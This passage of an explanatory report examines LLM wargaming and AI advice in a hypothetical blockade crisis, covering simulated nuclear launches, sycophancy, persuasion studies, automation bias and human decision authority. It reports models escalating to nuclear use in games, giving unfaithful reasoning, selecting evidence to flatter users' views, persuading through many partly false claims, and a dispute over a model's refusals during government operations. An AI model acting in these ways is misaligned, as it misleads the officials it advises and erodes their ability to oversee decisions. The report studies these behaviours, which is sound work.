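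Still, the game can't be the whole explanation. In Touchent's English tests, a launch always guaranteed victory, but Claude Opus launched only when Alpha was losing. Post-training probably affects how reluctant a model is to launch, and the game probably determines how much it loses by holding back. Training texts may mainly influence the arguments the model uses once it has to choose.

The ministry could test part of this by running four versions of the Lorrin game, in which Kasmar either has an explicit goal or doesn't, and the players either choose from a menu or write their own moves. After fifty games of each, the staff would compare how often Kasmar opens fire. If the goal raises that rate by the same amount with and without a menu, the menu isn't responsible for the increase. Separating the effect of the texts from that of post-training is harder, because it requires running the same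 model before and after post-training, and often only the developer has the earlier version.

### What a thousand runs can measure

A model can play the Lorrin game a thousand times for less than it costs to bring six officials together for a day. The repetition makes the results precise, but it doesn't make the model any more like Kasmar. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale, which gives a very exact weight that is still too high.

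The error in such an experiment has two parts:

observed rate - real rate = (model's rate - real rate) + chance error

The model's rate is how often this model, with this prompt, would open fire in an unlimited number of games. The real rate is how often a government in Kasmar's position would do so. More runs shrink the chance error, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, but they don't change the difference in brackets, which is the model's bias.

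Suppose a real government would open fire in 10 per cent of such crises and the model does so in 30 per cent. After ten games, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a result of 30 per cent runs from about 2 to 58 per cent, which is almost useless but includes the real rate of 10 per cent. After a thousand games, the interval narrows to about 27 to 33 per cent, and the analyst would rule out the real rate with great confidence.

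Using several models helps if their biases differ. If one company's model fires in 5 per cent of games and another's in 40, the ministry at least knows that the choice of model matters. But if four models all fire in 25 to 40 per cent, they may share a bias, perhaps because they learned from the same books. In the comparison with students, agreement was slightly higher among the models alone than among the models and students together.

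An analyst may get more reliable results by comparing two versions of the game. Suppose the simulated Kasmar opens fire in 30 per cent of games when the ambassador keeps the route secret and in 45 per cent when he announces it. If the model is too aggressive by the same amount in both versions, the bias cancels out and the 15-point difference is right. But a model may also overreact to particular details. If GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to deadlines than people do, comparing games with and without a deadline would exaggerate the deadline's effect.

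Repetition is still worth the effort, since the ministry can learn little from a single run of an inconsistent model, even about that model. To detect a bias, however, it needs to compare the model with something else, such as games with human players. League and Dawson note that games push people towards action more than real life does. There are also no real cases of nuclear war between states to use for comparison.

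### Is it a wargame if nobody plays?

Panda and Reddie argue that treating a game between models as a wargame is a category error. In their view, wargaming is a method for studying how people think under strategic conditions, and it produces evidence about people. Players bring professional habits and risk tolerances shaped by their careers. They say AI-only games treat wargaming as a search for the best move. Their objection would remain even if the models played better.

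Payne uses his games to test theories of international relations, including the theory that material power decides outcomes. GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear arsenal in the games without a deadline but lost to every other model, and Payne concludes that capability brings no benefit unless a state is willing to use it. However, his scoring awarded territory to the side that took the more severe action, so a restrained player was likely to lose however many warheads it had. Payne's conclusion may well be true of states, but on Panda and Reddie's view, his result describes GPT-5.2 and the rules of the game and does not weaken the theory that material power decides outcomes.

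League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. But they want the definition of wargaming to cover the thinking of any decision-maker, because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make future decisions. If Kasmar's leaders consult a model, its tendencies affect how the crisis unfolds, and a ministry has good reason to study them. The two sides disagree more about how much governments will rely on these systems than about the evidence.

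Researchers studying how a model decides also need to know how far they can trust its written reasoning. Payne draws heavily on the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning his models produced. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns against assuming that such private logs directly show how a model thinks, and League and Dawson list falsely reported reasoning among the known faults of AI players. In Touchent's English runs with Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral words, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral words predicted the decision well, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

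Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model could ever replace a person in a matrix game, a type of wargame in which players argue for what their moves should achieve. Human players forget things, and they arrive with a grudge against the organiser or a soft spot for someone on the other team. Cohen argues that these quirks make games more like real conflicts, where the people making decisions have the same weaknesses. She also counts it as a disadvantage that a model draws on far more information than even the best-informed official.

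A designer can imitate some of this. Payne gave his models a memory that faded. It covered their opponent's last five turns, and only major betrayals stayed in it longer, losing about 15 per cent of their weight each turn. But Payne chose this rule himself, and as Cohen says, it isn't clear what people forget, how much, or how accurately they remember the rest. A designer can also write a grudge into a persona, as Snow Globe's users write hawks and doves, but the game would still lack the oddities that nobody thought of, which are the ones that would surprise the ministry.

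Suppose that models play the Lorrin game 300 times and Kasmar fires on the convoy in 120 of them. Panda and Reddie would let the analyst report that this model, with this prompt, opens fire in about 40 per cent of games. That is useful to know before taking the model's advice, but it isn't evidence of how Kasmar would behave. League and Dawson would let her draw some conclusions about Kasmar if its staff were known to use a similar model, provided she had first varied the goals and compared the players with something outside the model. Cohen would advise her to have people play Kasmar.

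*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* recommends using such experiments to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses, but says they can't replace research with human subjects. The analyst could read the 120 games, notice that Kasmar usually fires after a tanker ignores a warning, and ask regional specialists to play out that moment. If they fire too, the ministry will have evidence from people for a pattern it first noticed in the models' games.

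*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a stronger claim. Its author ran hundreds of simulated crises and found that leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, not when their state was about to collapse. He had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises and political-military analysis, and he takes the agreement as confirmation. Agreement between models and people is the kind of outside check that League and Dawson ask for. It would be stronger evidence if someone else had designed the exercises, because an author who expects leaders to use nuclear weapons at that point may write both the prompts and the exercises in ways that produce that result.

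## Does a model's help improve human judgement?

An analyst who has read 120 simulated attacks on a convoy will probably rate the danger differently afterwards, even if she knows that the games are evidence about the model, not about Kasmar. Researchers study this effect by comparing people who consult a model with people who don't. On questions with known answers, a model's help often makes people more accurate on average, but some people do worse with it. None of the experiments described here had diplomats choose between policies in a real crisis.

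A model's help can harm human judgement in four ways. An official may stay too close to the first suggestion she reads, accept a suggestion that is wrong, or see mostly evidence for the view she already held. She may also mistake a fluent argument for a well-founded one.

### The first number on the page

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. People start from that number and adjust, but usually too little. Suppose a model tells half the Lorrin desk that the risk of shots is 10 per cent and the other half that it is 40. If the first group's own estimates then average 18 per cent and the second group's 30, the 30-point difference between the suggestions has produced a 12-point difference between the estimates, or 40 per cent of the gap.

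Professional experience may not do much to prevent anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as heavily as they did the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it. The result suggests that a ministry can't learn by asking its staff whether a model has anchored them, though the experiment tested listing prices rather than advice from a model.

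Anchoring can also harm a group more than it harms any one member. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a trial from November 2023 in which 991 online participants forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. Some had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record. Others had the same model with instructions that made it overconfident and likely to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

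On five of the questions, people with the biased assistant made smaller errors on average than the control group (0.47 compared with 0.67 on the study's scale), but their median forecast was further from the truth (0.28 compared with 0.15). A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low. If ten officials all consult the same model first, they may all err in the same direction, and their median answer will then be little better than the model's. The evidence for this is mixed, because the group with the biased assistant had the better median when the results included a sixth question, about Bitcoin, that many participants seem to have misunderstood.

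### When the machine is wrong

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, treating it as a substitute for examining the evidence themselves. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias and aversion to AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

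Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could keep or change their own. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that wrong AI advice misled the cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

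Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish this because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when its testing was incomplete, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates people's distrust. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping a correct answer in those trials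 doesn't mean rejecting the advice.

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong aversion to its advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage, but less when the advice came with an explanation. Aversion can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

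An official with a convoy memo would find it harder to spot bad advice than the cadets, who could see from the aircraft's tail that the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft out of their main analysis because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. Most strategic advice resembles those harder cases. Better models won't necessarily make officials more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Robyn Scott of Apolitical, which trains public servants, called this "sleeping at the wheel" at a panel on AI in diplomacy.

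### A model that agrees with the question

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it adapts its answers to the views of the person asking. Post-training on people's ratings can encourage this, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that even a perfectly logical person will become too confident if she doesn't realise that the model chose its evidence to fit her view.

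Suppose an official suspects that Kasmar is bluffing. She tells the model so and asks what the file contains, and it gives her three reports that fit a bluff. If a report picked at random would fit 80 per cent of the time when Kasmar is bluffing and 40 per cent when it isn't, each report that fits doubles the odds of a bluff. Three would raise an even chance to 89 per cent. But if the model looked for reports that fit, it would have found three whether or not Kasmar was bluffing, and her estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

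Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people a simple puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and said how confident they were. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all the numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two.

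| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a list | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as one designed to confirm people's guesses. When it was told to be warm and flattering, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule, so the problem seems to have been the choice of examples more than the praise.

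*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a much broader experiment with a more encouraging result. It gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a right answer, they improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

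Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. The flattery did have an effect, because the chatbot brought people together less when it was told to be more sycophantic. The balance between information and flattery may also explain why the puzzle turned out so differently. In the puzzle, the chatbot contributed little except its choice of sequences, so nothing else in the conversation could make up for any bias in that choice. An official who has a file of cables and reads them herself is better placed than the puzzle-solvers.

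An older experiment found more harm, but it used an unusual comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had 800 people talk to versions of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. According to Batista and Griffiths, people trusted the agreeable version more, and it made them surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that comparing an agreeable version with a critical one doesn't show how either differs from having no AI.

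### More claims, more agreement

Besides flattering users by agreeing with them, a model can talk people out of their views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well models do this. Their study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first appeared in June 2026 and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind.

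The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems shifted views by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

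The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were barely more likely to feel that the other side had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims in a conversation were false (a correlation of 0.05).

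Even a convoy that passes without incident proves little, so events may never expose a memo about Lorrin that is persuasive but wrong. If the officials choose the paper with the most convincing list of points, they may be rewarding length and never find out. Satisfaction surveys won't reveal the problem either, because people who talked to the AI systems felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

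When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister facing a five-week fuel shortage will decide within days of reading the memo.

These AI systems were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with an AI or human adviser, or decided without advice. Participants rated the AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human one, but the three groups' donations did not differ. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to raise money for a charity, it got people to give an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. The instruction may explain much of this contrast,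 although the studies also differ in other ways. An official who types "Make the case for a convoy" is also instructing the model to persuade, and she is the first person the result could persuade.

### Better forecasts, for some people

The 2023 forecasting trial is the clearest evidence of benefit on the kind of questions a ministry asks. Across all six questions, people with the well-instructed assistant had errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's, and those with the biased assistant 28 per cent smaller. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 40 and 30 per cent. Even the biased assistant helped, which suggests that part of the benefit came from discussing the questions in numbers, something the control group's chatbot wouldn't do. But the participants were members of the public, and experienced analysts may already work in numbers.

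Models have since become much better forecasters. On ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about world events, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A fair test now has to compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the model working alone, because a person who forecasts better with a model's help may still be less accurate than the model alone.

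*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) made both comparisons in a small pilot in Berkeley, using Polymarket questions about economics, business and international relations. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would get 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average score |
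| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone | - | 5.5 |

The people who checked a guess with the model did worse than a coin toss, and Ming's notes suggest they used it to reinforce their opinion rather than challenge it. The nine who reasoned with the model looked for events that might upset the forecast and left the data to the model. They scored higher than other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and taking another person's perspective.

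This table is too weak a basis for a training course. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so those who reasoned with the model may have forecast well because they were careful people, whether or not the model helped. The nine participants also worked in teams of three, so their results are closer to three independent cases than nine. The pilot excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which suggests a fault in the records because a squared error cannot be negative. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

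Evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet introduced an AI platform in 2023. The analysts' reports drew on 40 per cent more sources and covered 34 per cent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent. A ministry that judged such a tool by the range of sources in its papers would miss a similar loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues think that the analysts struggled to combine so much material, especially when they were busy. The platform was not randomly assigned, so other causes are possible, though tests on other platforms found no such effect.

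The difficulty of the task also matters. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study of security decisions in which people with a model got better at routine work, such as spotting fraudulent emails. On harder problems, such as choosing a defence against an advanced attacker, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions.

### Which working habits have evidence behind them?

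Officials are usually advised to write down their own view before they consult a model. The cadets did this, as did Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, and most of them coped well with the advice that followed. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither can show that the habit helped. Ming's nine checkers also started with a view of their own and did worst of all. A written estimate is still useful because it shows how far the model changed the writer's view, which the estate agents couldn't judge from memory. Junior staff may gain the most from writing one. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that writing with AI can replace the exchanges with mentors through which new analysts learn to think, though this isn't an experimental result.

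Once the official has written down her view, she should probably keep it out of the prompt. Batista and Griffiths cite tests on seven families of models in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Those tests measured the models' answers, not people's decisions. The closest test on people is the number puzzle, where participants did best when the sequences were unrelated to their guesses. Neither result comes from foreign policy, but it takes no more effort to ask "What explains the timing of the inspection zone?" than "Is Kasmar bluffing?"

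The evidence for asking a model for the strongest opposing case is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. When the chatbot gave people number sequences that contradicted their guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent with the default chatbot, but random sequences led to about twice as many correct answers as contradictory ones. One likely reason is that a counterexample can be too narrow. If someone thinks the numbers go up by two, the chatbot might offer 2, 8, 14, which still goes up in equal steps and so invites another wrong guess. Similarly, an official who asks for the best case against the view that a blockade is a bluff may hear about an invasion and never consider the regional commander. She would do better to ask first for every blockade since 1945 that meets a fixed definition, however it ended, and then look for cases that don't fit her view. A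 model can write a strong case against almost any plan, so a strong case is weak evidence against the plan.

These experiments do not show whether following the advice to consult models from several developers protects human judgement. Doing so can usefully reveal disagreement, but a second model given the same leading question may flatter the official in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the average one was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment. Different companies' models also tend to offer similar ideas.

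Limiting the length of a model's replies has better experimental support than most of the usual safeguards, although it is rarely listed among them. In the persuasion study, limiting a model to about 50 words a message, sent at human speed, reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The study did not test length and speed separately, and short replies contain fewer of the ideas an official may want. A sensible compromise might be to allow long lists while the official is collecting options and set a word limit once she is choosing between them.

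The cadets provide some indirect support for training. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends teaching officials how models work and how to ask precise questions, but it bases this on tests of models, not of trained officials. It would also be worth teaching officials to ask for sources, which only one of the six players did in the CIA's April 2025 game, though none of the experiments here tested whether asking improves decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best protection against automation bias is to have people verify the output independently, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A list of references could also increase misplaced trust if an official never opens them. She can check a model's claim that insurers can cancel war cover at seven days' notice by reading the policy, but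 the source for a prediction that Kasmar's captains won't fire may turn out to be another person's guess.

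## Why do humans keep the final decision?

Someone has to decide about the convoy even if nobody can check whether Kasmar's captains will fire. The minister has this decision authority, which means the recognised power to choose an action and the responsibility for its result. Defenders of this arrangement argue that choosing goals is a political act, that someone must answer for the outcome, that developers can't use training to remove errors they can't detect, and that other governments judge a country's intentions by who gave the order. The argument about errors is probably the most popular, but it is the weakest.

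### Setting the goals

Better forecasts couldn't settle the two officials' dispute over how bad a lasting blockade would be. Someone has to settle it on behalf of the country, and in a democracy voters can remove a government that does so, but not a model or its developer.

Taken alone, this shows only that people should set the goals. The minister could score a lasting blockade at -4 and a war at -10, then let a model choose. Governments already do something similar when they give a central bank an inflation target and let its staff set interest rates. But everyone can see the inflation rate, and a legislature can question the governor if it stays too high, while the ministry has no comparable figure to watch during a blockade.

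The minister also can't write down everything she cares about in advance. Suppose the model proposes leaking the gambling debts of Kasmar's coastguard commanders so that they have to resign. Her table has no score for blackmail, so a model that followed it wouldn't count the blackmail against the plan. She finds out what she thinks of the idea when she reads it. That is a reason for her to review the options as well as set the goals, though she hardly needs to review details such as the order in which the tankers sail.

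### Answering for the result

If a minister approves a plan and a tanker sinks, parliament can question her, an inquiry can read her papers and the prime minister can dismiss her. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody can hold it accountable for what happened. The prospect of an inquiry also gives the minister a reason to ask awkward questions before she approves the plan.

However, a person can answer for a decision without making it. Ministers answer for thousands of choices by staff they have never met, and a minister who let a model choose could answer for its choice too. This works only if she had a real chance to understand the choice or stop it. Otherwise, dismissing her would do little to improve the next decision, and the people who set up the system might escape attention.

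### What other governments see

When the minister announces the convoy on television, Kasmar's leaders can infer that she probably means it, because she will look weak at home if the tankers turn back. Political scientists call the damage a leader suffers by backing down in public an audience cost. Allies make a similar judgement about whether her promise of an escort still holds. If they believed a model had made the promise, they would have to wonder whether it would hold under next month's version.

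Delegation can also make a threat more believable, because if a machine fires automatically, nobody can lose their nerve and stop it. Writers on deterrence have long recognised that giving up control can be an advantage. But the ministry wants Kasmar to back down through mediation, so it needs someone who can call off the frigates in return for a concession.

The argument also depends on what other governments know. If the minister signs whatever the model ranks first and nobody outside finds out, Kasmar sees the same thing it would have seen if she had thought about it for a week. The argument rests mainly on theories of signalling, because governments have little experience of crises in which software made the choices.

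### Nobody has verified the minister either

The argument about errors has a true premise. If a model assumes too readily that captains won't fire, and no scorer can detect the mistake, further training may leave it in place or teach the model to defend it more fluently.

But nobody has tested the minister's judgement about Kasmar either, so the lack of a test would rule out the minister as well as the model. Kennedy's advisers were experienced, yet most of them at first favoured attacking Cuba. An essay in *War on the Rocks* argues that human players in wargames have biases from their backgrounds that are difficult to assess or control for, and that their physical and mental state varies from day to day. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared experts and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis, but it could show only where their choices differed, not whose would have turned out better.

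One argument for leaving the final decision to humans is that governments relying on the same model would share its errors. Suppose five allied governments must each judge whether Kasmar will fire, and each minister is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least three of the five will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If all five follow one model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, all five will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. A majority of the alliance is therefore wrong more often with the model, even though the model is a better judge than any one minister.

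Real ministers share intelligence reports and read the same newspapers, so their errors overlap and the advantage of having several of them decide is smaller than if they erred independently. This is also an argument for variety rather than for people. Five models with very different faults would work as well, although models from different companies tend to offer similar ideas.

Models trained on people's ratings may also learn to sound right, but so do politicians, so this hardly favours the minister.

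The arguments about goals, responsibility and signalling do not assume that people judge better than models, so they would still apply if the model were right more often than the minister. In that case, though, keeping her in charge would mean that the country sometimes suffered from a mistake the model would have avoided.

### If models become the better strategists

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shall We Play a Game?* that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts' ability in strategic planning and "will one day surpass it". They expect further progress because models can handle longer tasks and have improved at persuasion and at making judgements. Their paper reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames, sorting the games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have. It finds that research has shifted sharply towards games in which players can propose anything.

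Developments since then have mostly supported their prediction. The best systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on one continuing test, and Payne found that his models brought up credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity without being told to. It would be rash to dismiss the prediction, but it is hard to confirm. Matlin and colleagues report that there are no standard methods for measuring how well a model performs over long tasks that involve people, and that using models as judges introduces systematic errors. Without such methods, nobody will know when models have overtaken the experts at strategy.

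They also do not conclude that governments should hand decisions over to AI. They call for more research on safety and on explaining what models do, and warn that the risks grow when AI systems both play and adjudicate, because people then oversee less of the game.

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) thinks leaders may never hand over strategy to AI completely, but fears they could become "helpless observers", afraid to interrupt an exchange between models that moves faster than they can. He imagines governments whose models mostly compete against other governments' models. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in various scenarios and then discuss the results. This evidence, which he describes as anecdotal, suggested to him a world in which agents trade dozens of moves a day, and in which even models that have information about the risk of escalation can spiral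 towards conflict.

Suppose Kasmar's model made 40 moves a day and the minister needed half an hour to consider each one. She would need 20 hours a day, which she couldn't sustain. If each delay harmed her country, her staff would soon press her to let a model reply. This version of the case against human authority relies on the model's speed and doesn't require it to have good judgment.

Whether a minister has time to decide depends on the kind of move. Computer attacks and missile defence can be over before she can respond. A tanker travels at 14 knots and Lorrin's fuel lasts for weeks, which leaves her time to decide. If Kasmar sends forty diplomatic messages in one day, the ministry doesn't have to answer each one. The ministry could decide beforehand which replies its staff or software may send on their own, such as acknowledging a radio warning, and which must wait for the minister.

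### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The best-known American rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them.

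The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. If the frigates in the Lorrin convoy were American, it would cover an automatic gun on board that shot down incoming missiles, though the gun wouldn't need the senior approvals if an operator supervised it. It would not cover the model that recommended sending the frigates, even though that recommendation could do far more to start a war.

Even for weapons, the central phrase, "appropriate levels", is vague. The Arms Control Association complains that the 2023 directive, like the one it replaced, doesn't explain what it means. CNAS (2023) notes in its annotated copy that the wording hadn't changed and that American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which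 has used armed drones. It doesn't bind the State Department either.

The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, come closer to covering advice. They require staff to use appropriate judgement and care, to remain responsible for how they use AI, and to have an appropriate understanding of how a system works, with methods that others can audit. A planning officer could reasonably read this as a duty to know why a model recommended the convoy, though here too somebody has to decide what counts as "appropriate".

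In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It made a similar statement with Britain and France that year. The word "informing" extends the US commitment to some of the warnings and assessments that reach the president before the decision.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject. It covers only the decision itself, so a leader who followed a model's advice without question would arguably still comply. Russia did not join the statement, which is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and other countries have no inspectors who could check what software a president's advisers consult.

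### Speed as a policy

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) puts speed first, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. One of the memo's seven main projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would give three million staff access to leading models at all classification levels, so an officer could use one on a real convoy plan.

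Much of the memo is sensible. Old software can be dangerous too, and field tests within days may reveal faults that a two-year review would miss. But its unclassified text contains no requirement for human judgement, and several of its measures could weaken that judgement. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, so staff who have spent months learning where a model goes wrong may have to start again with its successor. He also orders the department to track how much people use AI and how quickly it moves, so an officer who ignores a bad recommendation might make her unit look slow. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a funding review.

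The memo also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. US national security agencies had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the company objected to two uses. According to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, it argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Talks with the Pentagon failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

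The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be illegal retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

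Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the appeals court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It held that the law required a risk but not bad intent, which the dissenting judge disputed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

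Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request in a court filing, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not yet done so, and the designation remained in force.

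Both sides can present their position as a defence of human control. The Pentagon doesn't want a company's terms, or a model's refusal, to block an operation that elected leaders have lawfully approved. Anthropic doesn't want an unreliable model to choose a weapon's targets without a person involved. But neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerns ordinary advice, so both sides' terms would allow a planning assistant to persuade a minister to send a convoy. For a foreign ministry, the dispute is mainly a reason to be able to see a crisis through without any particular company's model, since a refusal, a court ruling or a president's order could make that model unavailable.

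### When the minister only signs

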